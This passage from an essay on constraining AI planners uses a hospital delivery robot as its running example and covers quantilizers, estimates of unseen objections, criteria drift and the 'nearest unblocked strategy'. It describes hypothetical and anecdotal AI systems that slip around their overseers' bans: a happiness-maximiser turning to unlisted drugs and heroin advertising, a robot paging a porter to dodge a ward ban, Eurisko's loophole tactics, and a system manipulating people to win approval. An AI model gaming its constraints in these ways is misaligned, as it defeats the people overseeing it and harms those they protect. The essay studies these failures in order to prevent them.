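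Limiting how hard the planner searches is another option. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposes a system that ranks plans by score and then picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the very best. The plans come from a base distribution, which might be the plans that human porters would make. Picking this way makes any particular plan at most 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

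expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

If 1% of the base plans are bad and the system picks from the top tenth, its choice is bad at most 10% of the time. Taylor also proves that no other method with the same guarantee for every possible cost achieves a higher expected score.

The guarantee suits tacit judgment because nobody has to say what makes a plan bad. But it is weak unless the base plans are very safe. To cap the chance of a bad plan at 2% when 1% of base plans are bad, the hospital would have to pick from the top half, which gives up much of the benefit of planning. If it picked from the top hundredth, the cap would be 100%. The cap also applies to each choice separately, so the risk adds up over thousands of trips.

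### Objections of a new kind

So far the calculations have treated all bad plans alike, but the hospital may care more about whether the next objection will be something new. I. J. Good published an estimate for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in n observations, the chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind is about

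N₁ / n

Suppose the nurse reviews 300 plans and objects to 24 of them. Eleven objections concern noise, six concern blocked doors and three concern the lifts. Each of the other four is the only one of its kind. The chance that the next plan draws a new kind of objection is about 4 in 300, or 1.3%. If those four kinds had each come up several times, the estimate would be close to zero, and the hospital would have better reason to think it had heard most of her concerns.

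The estimate depends on how the objections are grouped. If beeping outside Ward 4 and beeping outside Ward 5 count as different kinds, more kinds will appear only once. The estimate is also zero when there are no objections. A short review is far too little evidence for zero, so the 3/n bound is better in that case.

The refinement loop causes a more serious problem. If an engineer blocks each kind of plan as soon as the nurse objects to it, no kind can appear twice. The formula then gives only the average rate of new objections so far, which may be much higher than the present rate. To use it properly, the hospital must collect objections to a whole batch of plans before writing any constraints. Few engineers would want to wait, but the delay wouldn't wake anyone because the nurse is only reviewing the plans.

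### Why objections return when the planner gets new options

A bound from a random sample stops applying when the planner can do things it couldn't do before. The new plans are also arguably likely to be bad in familiar ways. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article about the design of advanced AI systems, points out that if someone forbids a system's top-ranked plan, the next one may be a very similar plan that just avoids the ban.

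The article describes a hypothetical AI system with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When its programmers make it more capable, it discovers heroin, so they add a large penalty for giving people heroin. It becomes more capable again and discovers cocaine. The programmers penalise every drug on the official list, so it plans research into a drug that isn't on the list. Further penalties lead it to consider building a separate machine to administer the drugs, paying humans to do it, and running an advertising campaign for heroin.

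In the article's notation, the system's preferences in round i are Uᵢ, and its best available plan is Xᵢ. The programmers dislike Xᵢ and add a penalty Pᵢ:

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

The new best plan seems fine until the system has more options. The system then finds Xᵢ₊₁, which is very similar to Xᵢ but differs just enough to avoid the penalty.

The article expects this to happen under three conditions:

- **The system searches for plans that achieve a goal.** Whatever made the forbidden plan attractive will probably make a similar plan attractive too.
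- **The setting is too complicated for anyone to list all the similar plans.** In noughts and crosses, people can check every square and make sure that a ban on the centre has no loophole. Nobody can do this for every chemical that affects the brain.
- **The system has no exact definition of what people value.** A chess program doesn't need endless corrections to its play, because the rules define exactly what counts as winning.

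These conditions help explain why results in this field differ. Sudoku has an exact definition of success, so constraint acquisition can finish. In the pathology laboratories, additions slowed to a few hours' work a year, and no planner was choosing which blood samples arrived. The delivery robot meets all three conditions because it searches for fast routes through a complicated building and has only a partial account of what a good night on the ward requires.

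Suppose the robot has worked for a year under a night ban on Ward 4 without an objection, and the hospital then connects it to the staff paging system. The planner can now page a porter to take the linen across the ward on a squeaking trolley. This plan satisfies the ban because no robot enters Ward 4, but the trolley wakes the same twelve patients. The year without objections provided no evidence about this plan because the planner couldn't have proposed it before then.

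New bad plans can also appear when nobody has added any options. A new constraint can rule out the top-ranked plan, so the planner returns another permitted plan that the nurse has never seen. An objection may therefore seem to create a fault that the specification already allowed.

A real case comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat entered in a naval wargame tournament in the early 1980s. It used warships as fuel tenders so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with undamaged ones at the back. The organisers changed the rules to make swapping slower. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one new tactic, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet. This is one anecdote from the program's designer, but it meets the conditions well, and the new tactic was hardly more sensible than the one it replaced.

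Paul Christiano, commenting on the article, agreed with most of it but questioned how much it matters. He thought a system built to maximise X with some bad solutions ruled out "looks totally doomed" for many reasons, so sensible developers would build something else. The reply was that other designs, such as AI systems that act on human approval, would probably end up maximising something too. Whoever is right about advanced AI, planners that pursue a goal under a list of constraints are in common use, and the argument applies to them to the extent that they meet the conditions.

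### Learning the general rule, or permitting only approved plans

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests having the system learn what its corrections have in common. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owner tells it not to break white vases. Next it breaks a blue one, and then a red one. The robot should work out from the first few corrections that its owner doesn't want it to break vases, instead of waiting for a ban on every colour.

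A general rule would deal with many similar plans at once, including some that the system can't yet carry out. A preference for simple rules helps in the vase example, because "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of vase colours. But the simplest rule isn't always the right one. If people press a button whenever they approve of something, "get people to press the button" may fit the evidence better than any rule about vases. Armstrong similarly worries that the system might learn to manipulate people, and leaves open whether enough examples could teach it most of the restrictions people want.

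Arbital's article argues that human values vary in so many ways that a set of examples labelled "not what we meant" is unlikely to cover them all. The disagreement is partly about how much information about people a system has before it sees the examples. A language model trained on a great deal of text about what people dislike has more to generalise from than a program that starts with only a list of colours and objects.

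Mechqrane and Bessiere provide some evidence that language models can generalise from an objection. In their system, a user who rejects an example also explains why in ordinary language. A language model turns the reason into constraints, and the user confirms or rejects each one. A single answer, such as "the sum of the values of each row must be equal to 100", can produce a constraint for every row. The researchers collected written feedback on Sudoku from 12 people and used it to design a more realistic test, in which the system needed very few questions. This is encouraging, but the rules of Sudoku surely appear many times in the model's training data, whereas the unwritten rules of Ward 4 don't appear there.

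A general rule can also forbid too much. A robot that learns never to break glass can't empty the bottle bank, and nobody will see the plans it discards.

Arbital's article recommends permitting only categories of plan that people have actively approved. New options then stay forbidden until someone approves them, so the robot can't page a porter just because an engineer has connected it to the paging system. This makes reviewers' past silence more useful, because the planner keeps choosing among the same kinds of plan. It may also make some false exclusions easier to notice, since staff who want a new kind of delivery have to ask for it.

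The planner still picks the best plan within each category. If the hospital approves "carry linen to the theatres by the east lift", the robot can do that and still beep outside every door it passes. To prevent this, the category would have to be narrow in every respect that matters to the nurse, including those she hasn't thought about. Narrow categories also lead to more refusals, so a hospital that approves only routine linen trips would need a person to carry urgent blood.

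### Reviewers who change their criteria

All these calculations treat the boundary between good and bad plans as fixed. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) uses the term "criteria drift" for people revising their criteria while grading the output of language models. The criteria depend partly on the outputs people see, so replacing the model or rewording its instructions can change the criteria again. A new planner could therefore change both the plans the nurse sees and the standard she applies to them.

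Suppose halfway through her 300 reviews, a plan makes her realise that she minds robots standing in dark corridors. Her first 150 approvals don't count as evidence under the new standard, and the other 150 give an upper bound of about 2% instead of 1%. Some of her earlier refusals may also have become constraints she would no longer want. Constraint acquisition can't handle this because it treats every earlier answer as permanently correct.

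Shankar and colleagues also ask how to apply the revised criteria to ungraded outputs, and whether this kind of checking is ever finished. Hart's account of open texture suggests that it may never be, because people sometimes have no view about a kind of case until one turns up.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, and that language models did the same. It raises the question of how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs. The hospital should update the specification if the nurse has learned something about what her patients need. But if she has become sensitive to beeping because several of last week's robots beeped, a new rule might fit little beyond that week.

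The hospital could test this by giving two groups of nurses different plans to review first, and then the same second batch. If the groups judge the second batch differently, the first plans they saw probably influenced their criteria. To check a single nurse, it could mix plans she reviewed several months ago in with the new ones. One inconsistent answer wouldn't mean much, since the oncologist who scored the same plans twice changed 14% of the acceptability verdicts. But if the nurse now refuses most of the corridor plans she approved in the spring, her standard has changed, and the count of clean reviews should start again.
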